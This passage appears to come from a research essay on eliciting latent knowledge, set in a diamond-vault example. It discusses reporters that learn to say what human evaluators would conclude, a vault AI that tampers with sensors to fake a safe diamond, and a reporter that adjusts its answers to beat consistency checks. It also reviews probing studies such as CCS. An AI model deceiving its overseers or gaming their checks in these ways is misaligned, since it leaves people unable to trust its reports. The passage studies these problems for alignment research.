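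They use a similar point against an early proposal for translating between two models of the world. The proposal used bisimulation, which matches the states of one model to the states of another so that matched states produce matching observations and lead to matched states. Suppose someone has tampered with the sensors so that everything looks normal. The best match in the human model is the normal state, because this match exactly reproduces how the person expects things to develop. A state that the human model describes as "something is wrong but the sensors look normal" is a worse match.

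The mathematician Max Newman made a more general objection of this kind to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell had held that we know only the structure of the world behind our perceptions. Newman replied that any collection of things can be arranged into any structure if there are enough of them, so to know only the structure is to know little more than how many things there are. H is harder to dismiss as arbitrary than Newman's arrangements, which can be lists of pairs that nobody would take for a physical relation, because the predictor may already compute H to make its predictions.

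World clauses therefore exclude the human's conclusions only if someone fixes some words about the world beforehand. Lewis's fixed terms may be any words that people already understand, so the owner would like to include "carbon". But understanding the word doesn't tell the owner which of the predictor's variables represent carbon. Someone would have to find those variables another way, such as by studying the predictor's internal workings. If researchers found the variables for carbon, crystal structure and position, they could define the diamond from those with little need for the rest of the description.

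### A thousand labelled scenes

Suppose people have labeled 1,000 training scenes from the vault, 600 with the diamond on its pedestal and 400 without it, and have made no mistakes so far. A reporter that answers with D matches all 1,000 labels, and so does a reporter that answers with H.

Now suppose that in ten of the 400 scenes without the diamond, low sun through a skylight makes a glare on the empty pedestal that looks just like a cut stone. The labellers mark all ten as "diamond", and would do the same whenever the light fell that way. H now scores 1,000 and D scores 990.

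| | D | H |
|---|---|---|
| Labels matched | 990 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| When the variable is 1, there is crystalline carbon on the pedestal | 600 of 600 | 600 of 610 |
| When the variable is 1, a person would conclude that there is crystalline carbon on the pedestal | 600 of 600 | 610 of 610 |

Only the middle row favours D, and filling it in requires the predictor's variable for carbon. Training on labels uses only the top row. If the reporters output probabilities and are scored with a logarithmic rule, D scores best by assigning 100% to its 600 "diamond" answers, which all match the labels, and 97.5% to its 400 "no diamond" answers, of which 390 match. Its total penalty over the 1,000 scenes is then about 67 bits. H can assign 100% to every answer with no penalty. Any other advantage of D, such as greater simplicity, would have to be worth more than 67 bits to outweigh this difference.

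This depends on the errors being predictable. If the labellers had pressed the wrong key in ten random scenes, H would not contain those errors, because H is what a person would conclude, not what they type. Both reporters would then score 990. Even a glare has to fool the labellers more often than not. If the same glare fell on the empty pedestal in 30 scenes and fooled them in ten, a reporter that had to give the same answer in all 30 would do best to answer "no diamond", which matches 20 of the labels.

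Experiments on other tasks suggest that this distinction matters. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained networks similar to language models on problems such as addition and found that they still performed well with random errors in up to 80% of the training data. They did worse when the errors came from an earlier version of the model than with a similar rate of random errors. A model's own errors may be unusually easy for it to learn, so the gap could be smaller for errors made by people.

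People do make systematic errors, though. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a collection of 400,000 labelled documents used to train and test classifiers. Nobody had properly specified the boundaries between the categories, and the labels were often wrong in the same way in all three parts of the collection. A model trained on them learned the mistaken convention and was confident about the wrong labels. Errors like these are hard to find with the common method of looking for labels that differ from a trained model's predictions. In the vault, the predictions of a model trained on the ten glare scenes would match their labels, so the same check would probably not flag them.

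A trained model doesn't copy every mistake in its labels. In research on "weak-to-strong generalization", a more capable student trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can end up more accurate than the supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) explains that the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. If a reporter couldn't represent the glare, it might treat the ten labels as noise and answer correctly. But our reporter reads the state of a predictor that has just forecast the video, including the glare, so it can learn the mistake.

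Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to get cleaner labels. Labellers could penalise an answer only when they are confident it is wrong. An AI critic could point out how they might be mistaken, and they could withhold judgement if the objection seemed valid. Researchers could also find the few examples that most influence how the reporter behaves in confusing situations, and recheck or discard them. This last method doesn't depend on a trained model disagreeing with the label, so it might catch the glare scenes where the usual check fails. The tolerable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. With 10,000 examples it would have to be well below one in 10,000, and with a billion it might have to be around one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think careful labelling could achieve even the lower rate, and they are more worried that D and H would still fit the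 labels equally well.

### Honesty, truth and the evaluator

Friedl and colleagues prove theorems about both situations, mistaken labels and perfect ones. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net whose nodes represent facts about the world (chance nodes), the agent's choices (decision nodes) and the score it receives (utility nodes). An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it chooses. In the vault, the reporter's answer is a decision node, while the diamond's presence and the evaluator's verdict on it are chance nodes. The evaluator scores the answer 1 if it matches the verdict and 0 if it doesn't. The diamond affects the score only through the evaluator, because developers can't base a score directly on something they don't observe.

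They distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes. In one of their examples, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly report that a player is offside and the referee believes them, the referee's call is honest but not truthful. Another referee has linesmen who are never wrong, but he thinks they have taken bribes and overrules a correct report. His call is also honest but not truthful, because his mistaken suspicion led him to the wrong answer.

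If an agent's observations are enough to determine the right answer, then beyond some level of capability its best guess is always right, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. This makes it tempting to reward true answers in training and hope that the agent becomes honest.

By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and answers as the evaluator would. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The mistakes in the glare scenes are learnable because the reporter can infer both that the pedestal is empty and that the labeller will mark it "diamond". An agent is robustly capable if its way of answering gets the highest possible expected score on every distribution of cases in question. The score depends on matching the evaluator, so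 the highest-scoring answer in a glare scene is "diamond". An agent this capable gives that answer even though it has an accurate model of the world and believes there is no diamond.

The claim about the agent's beliefs rests on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, and Theorem 5.1 inherits its conditions. The earlier theorem holds for almost all diagrams with a single decision and a single score. It requires that the best way of answering change when the probabilities in the environment change, since otherwise an agent could score perfectly without learning anything about the world. It also requires that the answer not affect anything else that affects the score. This last condition is reasonable for a reporter trained on recorded scenes, but less so for one whose answers determine which plan the vault carries out next. The theorem also concerns only agents with the best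 possible score. A reporter that scored 990 out of 1,000 by always answering with D would not contradict it, although further training on the same labels would reward that reporter for changing.

Theorem 5.2 drops the assumption that the evaluator makes mistakes in training. The evaluator scores answers by its own best guess, which is always right on the training distributions but wrong on at least one distribution outside them. The theorem also assumes that the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce any agent that gets the best possible score in training. Under these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator. The proof compares two goals, one that rewards the most probable truth and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The same ways of answering are optimal for both goals throughout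 training, but the goals reward different answers where the evaluator errs. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model might learn to predict what the engineer would say, and then approve code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem shows only that training may produce the simulator, not how likely this is, and it assumes that the training method is indifferent among models with equal scores. Real training methods favor some of these models over others, for instance simpler ones, and the theorem doesn't apply to a method whose biases reliably exclude the simulator.

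Friedl and colleagues also assume the link between question and variable that the role description was meant to provide. In their setup, the developers, the agent and the true model all have the same variables, and each question refers unambiguously to one of them by name. "Is the diamond there?" therefore already refers to D, and the agent knows this. Even so, training on answers doesn't guarantee that the agent will report D. For a real predictor, we would first have to establish that the question is about D, because a reporter that took "diamond" to stand for H could sincerely answer "yes" in the empty room. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world.

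### Labels from people who know more

Labellers could catch some wrong reporters with harder cases, in which D and H differ and someone knows the truth. Friedl and colleagues note that people can sometimes turn a hidden variable into an observed one. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. Likewise, the owner could send someone into the vault after each training scene to touch the diamond. These labels would count against a reporter that answers with what a viewer of the footage would conclude, but not one that answers with what the visitor would report. The visitor's report differs from D if a plan can deceive or replace the visitor.

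Christiano and colleagues examine three more ambitious ways to improve the data. In the simplest, a trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and bases a plan on flaw 9. An observer checking for tampering thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is still there. The operator's label is "no diamond", so a reporter that simulates the observer gets the scene wrong and a direct translator gets it right.

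But another reporter also gets it right. It simulates an observer who patiently checks all one hundred flaws. In the notation used earlier, it answers

H₁ = h₁(v₁, a, v̂₂),

where h₁ is the best inference that anyone could make from the two videos and the plan using human concepts. Perfect inference would take too long in some cases. For example, if the operator encrypts a message, an observer might need an astronomical amount of time to recover it. The reporter therefore does the best it can. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the tampered camera will show a diamond, it must have worked out which flaw the operator exploited, and a reporter with comparable abilities can work that out too. If the predictor misses the trick, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer. Either way, the operator's labels give the direct translator no advantage over H₁.

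H₁ fails when a plan uses something that human concepts don't cover. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human knows about. The conditions look innocuous, so even the most patient observer wouldn't know what to check for. No operator would have labelled such a scene, except perhaps one who stumbled on the attack by accident.

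The next strategy is to teach the operators about the transistors. AI assistants would help them run experiments, propose hypotheses and understand the results, and the operators would use what they learned to devise and label harder tricks. Proposals for keeping these assistants trustworthy include debate between AI systems and breaking a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these work. The new labels then count against H₁, because inference with the old concepts gets the new tricks wrong.

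This counterexample concerns how much computation training takes. Gradient descent trains the predictor by adjusting millions of numbers until its forecasts improve, and nobody has to understand the adjustments. Science produces knowledge that people can follow, and there is no reason to expect it to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second model could easily take much more computation to train. They want a method that takes only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, so they have to allow for the predictor knowing things that the assisted humans haven't learned. A reporter can then answer with H₂, the best inference from the videos and the plan using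 everything that people could come to understand with the available computation. It gets every training label right, but it fails when a plan relies on something beyond that understanding.

Both strategies help. A plan would have to be much more ingenious to fool H₂ than to fool a tired labeller, and that might be enough for a vault facing ordinary thieves. But H₁ and H₂ are still human simulators that simulate better-informed humans. Like H, each satisfies the role description because its values are the conclusions of someone who accepts that description, or an improved version of it.

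*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model on judgements from evaluators of varying reliability and telling it how reliable each evaluator is. When the model is in use, developers ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. In the vault, this would mean training on the verdicts of hurried labellers, careful labellers and operators, then asking the reporter to extend the series. The series could lead to D or to the best-informed human who resembles the evaluators seen in training, and developers cannot tell from any of those evaluators' labels which of the two the model has taken "ideal" to mean.

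The third strategy that Christiano and colleagues consider, imitative generalization, would completely close the gap between human knowledge and the predictor's. A computer searches for the change to the human's own model of the world that would let people make the best predictions. People then adopt the improved model and use it to operate the vault and label the results. If the search is as efficient as gradient descent, it should find knowledge that assisted science would be too slow to reach, so labels based on that knowledge would count against H₂.

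This works if the improved model adds facts about transistors and does not change the meaning of "diamond" and "robber". In the worst case, the best model for prediction has no nodes with those meanings. It might describe the vault using concepts people have no words for, or it might keep a node called "diamond" and use it for something else, which is possibly worse because people might not notice. People who adopted this model could predict the footage extremely well but could not use it to label anything except the footage. To say whether the diamond was there, they would need to know which part of the new model was about diamonds, which is the same problem they originally had with the predictor.

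Christiano and colleagues don't regard this as hopeless. They compare it to being given the code of a simulation that contains our world, with enough computing power to run it and watch ourselves inside. Discovering the code might have taken thousands of years, but finding familiar objects in it could be much quicker, and the right correspondence might simply "click into place". They would still like to explain how to recognise the right correspondence for any model. Someone testing a candidate for "diamond" would presumably check whether it glittered, stayed put, scratched glass and appeared when people said it was there. A candidate built from that person's own conclusions would pass those checks at least as well as the diamond itself.

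## Why logical coherence does not separate truth from belief

Checking a candidate for glitter and hardness relies on what people know about diamonds. Logic supplies conditions that don't depend on that knowledge. Exactly one of "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "the diamond is not on the pedestal" is true, and "the diamond is on the pedestal and the door is shut" is true only if both halves are. These rules hold even in the empty room with the doctored feed. A program could therefore test a reporter on millions of scenes that nobody can label, and a reporter that answers with someone's opinions might eventually contradict itself.

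### How beliefs copy the truth

Take a viewer who has watched the footage and has a settled view about everything in it. Write B(p) = 1 if the viewer believes the sentence p, and B(p) = 0 if the viewer disbelieves it. If the viewer is coherent, then

B(not p) = 1 − B(p) and B(p and q) = B(p) × B(q).

Both equations still hold if we replace "the viewer believes" with "it is true that". The viewer's false beliefs about the empty room also satisfy them, so we can't detect the mistake from the pattern of yeses and noes.

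Belief is a worse copy of truth on questions the viewer hasn't settled. In the earlier case of the three guards, the viewer believes that one of them took the diamond without believing it of any particular guard. An "or" sentence can't be true in that way, so a test of yes-or-no answers could catch a reporter that said yes only to what the viewer firmly believes. The reporter can avoid this by giving probabilities. With P_h for the viewer's probabilities and o for what the viewer has seen, as before,

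P_h(p | o) + P_h(not p | o) = 1,

P_h(p or q | o) = P_h(p | o) + P_h(q | o) − P_h(p and q | o),

and so on for every other law of probability. The human simulator gets these numbers from the person's Bayes net, and exact inference in a Bayes net can't break the laws, however many combinations of sentences the tester tries.

People's beliefs are not always coherent. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and most of their participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. A coherence test would count against a reporter that copied such mistakes, but it would then favour one that simulates a person who reasons more carefully from the same footage. When the room is empty, that person also concludes that the diamond is there.

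### A true sentence that the viewer cannot affirm

Truth and belief differ on sentences such as "The diamond is gone, and the person watching concludes that it is there." In the empty room this is true, because D = 0 and H = 1, but the viewer does not believe it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although this could be true of the speaker. The viewer would have a similar difficulty asserting the sentence about the diamond.

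Suppose the viewer concludes that the diamond is there only if they are at least 98% sure. When H = 1, the viewer assigns at most 2% probability to the diamond being gone, and so at most 2% to the whole sentence. When H = 0, the viewer knows that the second half is false. A human simulator therefore never assigns the sentence a probability above about 2%. A direct translator affirms it in the empty room, if the predictor also represents what the viewer will conclude.

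Checking for logical coherence can't test for this difference, because denying the sentence of every scene is coherent. Logic doesn't require that a diamond ever vanish unnoticed. To detect the simulator, someone has to supply a scene in which the sentence is true, and the viewer can't do this from the same footage. Once convinced that the diamond is gone, the viewer no longer concludes that it is there, so the sentence is false. An operator who planned the trick could label the scene, but for the same reason couldn't identify a scene in which "the diamond is gone, and the operator concludes that it is there" is true.

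People do know that such cases exist. Suppose the viewer watches 1,000 scenes, is 98% confident in each that the diamond is there, and answers "diamond" every time. The viewer expects about 20 of these answers (1,000 × 0.02) to be wrong. If the scenes are independent, the viewer puts the chance that all the answers are right at less than two in a billion (0.98 to the power 1,000). So the viewer is practically certain that the sentence about undetected error is true of at least one scene, but denies it of each individual scene.

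Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after the author who believes every statement in a book but apologises in the preface for the errors that must remain. The viewer's 1,000 answers and the admission that one of them is wrong can't all be true. So for yes-or-no answers, the rule about "and" holds only for short lists. At 98% for each scene, the viewer thinks it slightly more likely than not that 34 given scenes all contain the diamond, and slightly less likely than not for 35. A tester could ask about whole batches and catch a simulator that answered yes to each scene but no to the batch. If the simulator gives probabilities, the contradiction disappears, because by the laws of probability, 98% for each of the 1,000 scenes means nearly zero for the whole batch.

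The tester might also ask, for each scene, whether the diamond is gone although the viewer concludes that it is there, and count the yes answers. If the viewer's confidence is well calibrated and the predictor correctly represents where the diamonds are, the direct translator answers yes about 20 times. A simulator that never answers yes looks suspicious, but one that answers "2%" each time gets the expected total right. The reporter from the prize counterexample, which picks at random one of the worlds the viewer considers possible, would also answer yes about 20 times. Those scenes would be chosen by chance, however, and the expected number of correct yes answers would be about 0.4. The viewer couldn't tell this reporter's list of scenes from the correct one using the footage alone.

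### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to find truth in real language models by its logic. These models process text rather than camera images, and as they do so they compute long lists of internal numbers, called activations. The researchers hoped that the activations would include some record of whether the text is true, and that few other features would obey the same logic as truth. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs neither correct answers nor the model's own answers.

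It starts from yes-or-no questions. "Are cats mammals?" becomes a pair of texts, x⁺, which ends in "Yes", and x⁻, which ends in "No". The model processes both, and the researchers record the activations. They then subtract from each "Yes" text's activations the average over all "Yes" texts, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word itself no longer separates the two groups. A probe, here a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, turns the adjusted activations into a number p(x), which should be the probability that x is true. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average over all pairs of

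[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + (min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)})².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A useless probe that always gave 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises a pair unless one of its probabilities is close to zero. With both terms, that probe has a loss of 0.25. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that gives 1 and 0 has a loss of 0. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and says yes if the result is above 0.5.

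Swapping "true" and "false" throughout doesn't affect consistency, so the loss can't determine which side of the probe means "true". For their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, but they also described a way to choose without labels. If two statements land on opposite sides, one of them is false, so their conjunction is false, and whichever side the conjunction lands on is the false side. This would work equally well for a probe that had found a coherent person's beliefs, because that person would also reject the conjunction. The method therefore identifies which side means "false", but not whose beliefs the probe has found.

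Across ten datasets, and averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. In one test, the researchers put a list of absurd questions and answers before each question (for instance, that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon). The accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers took this as initial evidence that CCS could find what a model knew when its output was wrong. But they also found that a list with correct answers had much the same effect, so the absurd list may have confused the model simply by being unusual. A simpler method, which ignores consistency and takes the direction in which the paired activations differ most, scored 70.1%, close enough to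 CCS's 71.2% to warn that the consistency requirement might add little.

### Probes that found something else

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss fits any yes-or-no feature of the questions equally well. Their Theorem 1 takes an arbitrary function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q, and the probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The proof is one line of substitution:

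[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + (min{h, 1 − h})² = 0 + 0 = 0.

The first bracket cancels, and one of h and 1 − h is always zero, so the loss is zero. The probe then answers every question with h, which could be the correct answer, what a particular person would say, or whether the question contains an even number of letters. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that for any probe and any set of answers, another probe has the same loss and gives those answers.

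The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a weighted sum of activations can express them or that training reaches them, so CCS may not find the letter count. What it finds in practice depends on which features stand out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added features to the texts and checked what each method found, using three language models (Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL) and 50 random seeds per method. For CCS, the seeds differ only in the probe's starting weights. They compared CCS with two methods that ignore consistency: principal component analysis (PCA), the simpler method just mentioned, and k-means, which sorts the pairs into two clusters. The main results come from Chinchilla.

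| Added to the text | PCA and k-means found | CCS found |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" at random | The random word | The random word in a substantial share of runs |
| Alice's stated opinion | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion |
| Examples of Alice avoiding the answer "company" | Mostly the correct topic | Alice's answer in almost half of runs |

In the first experiment, the questions asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and each text ended with one of the two random words. All three methods had done well on the unaltered texts, but adding the words reduced their accuracy to 50%, which is chance. In the second experiment, each text introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave the review, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.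 A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the activations contained the information about the reviews, but that information was less prominent than the distraction.

In the third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the final question. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and worked examples explained that Alice is an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company. Half of the texts were about companies. On those texts, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give. CCS did well on the other texts, so these probes had not failed in general.

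These effects varied between models. T5-FLAN-XXL, which had extra training to follow instructions, was less affected by the random words, and its probes tracked Alice's opinion only after she repeated it several times. In the third experiment, its probes were accurate with or without the anti-capitalist examples. The CCS probes on T5-11B seem mostly to have learned to detect whether a text was about a company.

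Farquhar and colleagues also caution that the probes may not have detected a representation of Alice's belief. In the second experiment, the text gives Alice's opinion as "positive" or "negative" and ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". A probe could separate these texts by whether the two words match, even if nothing in the model represents her belief. The third experiment rules out this shortcut because there is no stated opinion to match. But a feature for the answer that best continues the pattern would explain that result about as well as a feature for what Alice thinks.

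Farquhar and colleagues' broader argument doesn't depend on the probe having found Alice's beliefs. A later method could check other logical relations besides negation, and it would presumably no longer find bananas and sheds. But a model that predicts human text is likely to represent what various people believe, because this helps it predict what they write, and those beliefs will largely satisfy any consistency conditions that knowledge satisfies. Burns suggested in a separate essay that only a few features in a model would meet such conditions, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. In the vault example, even one of these would be enough to prevent consistency checks alone from identifying what the model knows.

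In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reached a similar conclusion with simpler materials, training CCS probes on plain statements and their negations in Meta's model LLaMA 30b. The probes achieved low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, and 50% is the lowest score the method allows. Most had learned to detect the word "not". At the model's last layer, the average probe output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for those with one, although only about half of each group was true. Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, but it didn't. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that once the most prominent difference is removed, the next most prominent one may not be knowledge either.

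Using correct labels didn't remove the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on labeled statements about animals, cities, companies and so on. At the last layer, these probes correctly classified 83% of scientific facts that weren't in the training data, but only 41% of negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to 53%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the training statements but no longer did when a "not" was inserted.

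Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that could have scored just as well on the original statements, including "true and commonly believed" and "believed by person X". They argue that coherence can't exclude these, because for any property P,

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1.

The equation is correct but proves a little less than it seems to. When CCS processes the negated statement, a probe for "true and commonly believed" estimates whether the negation itself is both. If x is a truth that few people believe, the probe gives both x and its negation a low number, and the consistency loss is high. "Believed by most people" does better on negation, but it can fail on "and". If one guard believes p and q, another believes only p and a third believes only q, then a majority believes each statement, but only one guard believes both. Full coherence thus excludes some of the rivals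 to truth that Levinstein and Herrmann propose, as they acknowledge. It does not exclude "believed by person X", the rival that matters in the vault, if X is coherent.

They add a requirement beyond coherence. A forecaster whose only source is an uncle who is always wrong about share prices can make excellent predictions by reversing everything the uncle says. But the uncle does not believe these predictions, since he invests according to his own. A probe might likewise extract good answers that play no part in how the model works. Following a 2023 paper by Harding, they suggest that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the system uses them for its task, and they can misrepresent it. These conditions rule out patterns that a probe has merely assembled, but H can meet all three. H carries information about the diamond, a predictor can use it to forecast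 what people in the video will do, and in the empty room it would misrepresent the diamond as present. The conditions do not settle whether H is a mistaken representation of the diamond or a correct representation of the viewer's conclusion.

### Two views in one model

If a predictor represents both D and H, perhaps researchers can find the two and compare them. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) did something similar with LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes video and text, using scenes in which a character's belief might be correct or mistaken. For each attention head, a small component that moves information within the model, it trained one probe on the character's belief and another on what an all-knowing observer would believe. A simple probe could read the character's belief from many heads. Some heads carried both views, so the probes could distinguish correct beliefs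 from mistaken ones.

This is good evidence that a model can represent a person's beliefs separately from the facts. But the probes needed labels for both, including for scenes in which the character is wrong. The experimenters had those labels because they knew what really happened in each scene. In the vault, a probe trained on a guard's mistakes might learn the facts, or it might learn only what better-informed labellers would conclude.

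A predictor may also represent truth and belief in the same place. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) attributes the difference between them in language models to how information is routed over a slot that serves both. If predictors work the same way, a probe aimed at that slot could read the diamond's true position on one occasion and somebody's belief about it on another.

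A language model's own view is also not very stable. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a change of context easily alters what such a model believes, and models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. An experimenter who tells a model something false may have changed its belief, started a role-play or prompted it to mislead, and it is hard to tell which. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tries to separate playing a role from actually adopting it by contrasting statements that people of a given era believed with statements that were false for that era. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) focuses on two failures, role-play and spurious correlations. The vault's predictor is a simpler case in one respect, since it forecasts video and nobody asks it to play a character. But if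 a training method needs a stable view to compare with the viewer's, we can't assume there is one.

### Comparing answers across scenes

The tests so far compare answers about a single scene or a single pair of texts. Christiano and colleagues consider running the same predictor on many inputs and looking for odd patterns in the reporter's answers. In the simplest case, a person finds two scenes with nearly identical plans and footage, but the tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene is probably reporting what a person would notice.

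A more detailed example uses the mismatch between what people expect to see and what the predictor forecasts. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault's AI prevents it. Over some range of plans, there is a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber and a 1% chance that it tampers with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Some of these plans have an innocent-looking property X, such as reading the same location in memory over and over. No human knows that this can corrupt neighbouring memory and help to disable the camera. Given X, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49%, while people still put it at 1%. The diamond therefore looks safe in about half of the scenes with X, although people expected about 2%.

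The human simulator explains the forecast footage as a person would. If the diamond looks safe, the vault either stopped the robber or tampered with the sensors, and people find these equally likely. They rarely suppose it did both, because either one is enough to explain the picture. Over 1,000 scenes with X, the two reporters would answer roughly as follows.

| | Human simulator | Direct translator |
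|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 250 | 490 |
| Diamond safe | 250 | 10 |
| Both | Fewer than 10 | 5 |
| Both, if the two were independent | About 60 | 5 |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and safety exclude each other far more often than they would by chance. Each answer is reasonable given the footage, and the pattern appears only in the whole set. A person can notice it without knowing which scenes involved tampering or how X works, so Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising reporters for such negative correlations. The penalty needs care because sensor tampering in a real vault might happen only after the defences had failed, and the negative correlation would then reflect what happened in the vault.

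The penalty makes the simulator's task harder because the simulator can no longer treat each scene separately. If the tester chooses the comparison scenes at random, a bad reporter may have to prepare for an enormous number of comparisons, and answering truthfully might take the least computation. But Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that could still cheat. It starts with the human simulator's probabilities for the current scene. It then searches for a property X of the scene and two events, such as tampering and the diamond's safety, that human inference would make suspiciously correlated given X. It shifts its probabilities to offset that correlation, without changing what they imply about the footage, and repeats this for other properties until the penalty is low enough. The adjusted answers have the right correlations but may still be wrong about any particular diamond.

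To shift in the right direction, this reporter needs information about where human expectations go wrong, and getting it by running the predictor on many more scenes could take more computation than direct translation. Christiano and colleagues suggest using a much smaller net instead. If the human Bayes net has N nodes and the predictor's has a trillion times as many, a net with only 2N nodes might already reveal many of the human errors. The reporter could run that net repeatedly with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to translate from the full predictor.

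Christiano and colleagues also have a general reason to expect that cheating is possible. If no false set of answers could pass the checks, the checks alone would determine the truth. But people usually need something more, such as a preference for simple theories, to choose between consistent stories. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is very far from watertight. They think it quite possible that some consistency check would make direct translation much easier than cheating, though they haven't found one.

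## What sensor tampering does to the description

A consistency check applies the same rules to every scene, whether or not anyone has tampered with the camera. The role description is more sensitive to tampering, because its observer clauses and world clauses agree only while the sensors work. Four scenes show where they disagree. Suppose the pedestal has a built-in jeweller's tester whose reading appears as a caption under the camera picture.

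In the first scene, nothing happens to the diamond. In the second, a thief takes it in full view. In the third, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens before taking the stone, but tape shows at the edges of the picture and the caption changes to "no diamond". In the fourth, a plan removes the diamond and replaces both the picture and the caption, leaving no sign that a viewer would recognise.

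| Scene | Camera image | Viewer's report | D | H | Clauses D breaks | Clauses H breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Glittering stone | The diamond is there | 1 | 1 | None | None |
| Open theft | Thief takes the stone, then an empty pedestal | The diamond is gone | 0 | 0 | None | None |
| Clumsy tampering | Glittering stone, with tape at the edges | Someone covered the lens and the diamond is gone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
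| Undetectable tampering | Glittering stone | The diamond is there | 0 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6 |

The table treats each clause as applying in both directions. A variable X satisfies clause 2 in a scene if X = 1 exactly when the camera shows a glittering stone, and it satisfies clause 5 if X = 1 exactly when there is crystalline carbon on the pedestal. If clause 2 required only that the camera show the diamond whenever the diamond is there, D would satisfy it in the doctored room, because D = 0. The conflict arises when someone infers from the picture that the stone is there, which is the purpose of having a camera.

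When tampering is undetectable, the clauses about cameras, reports and tests therefore fit H, while the clauses about carbon and scratching glass fit D. Clause 1 fits D if "glitters" describes the stone, since nothing on the pedestal glitters, but it fits H if "glitters" describes what viewers see. Clauses 7 and 8 don't distinguish the two variables, because the viewer believes that the stone has stayed where it was, in one place. A list of scenes can't settle clauses 9 and 10, which concern what explains the picture and what could happen unnoticed.

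A plan could also make a safe diamond look stolen, so that D = 1 and H = 0. This matters less to the owner, because the search rejects plans whose forecast video looks bad.

The number of clauses each variable breaks in the last row means little, because we could add clauses to either group. We would learn more from the owner's reaction. On learning what had happened, the owner would say that the picture was false, and would not conclude that diamonds needn't be made of carbon. People evidently allow exceptions to the observer clauses that they don't allow to the world clauses.

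### If nothing is interfering

Even the training cases require this reservation. Under clumsy tampering the camera shows a stone, the viewer isn't fooled, and both D and H break clause 2. Let C = 1 when the camera shows a glittering stone on the pedestal. C satisfies clause 2 without exception, but it can't be what "diamond" stands for, because people label the taped-over lens "no diamond" and C = 1 there. What people believe about cameras is closer to a normal-conditions clause:

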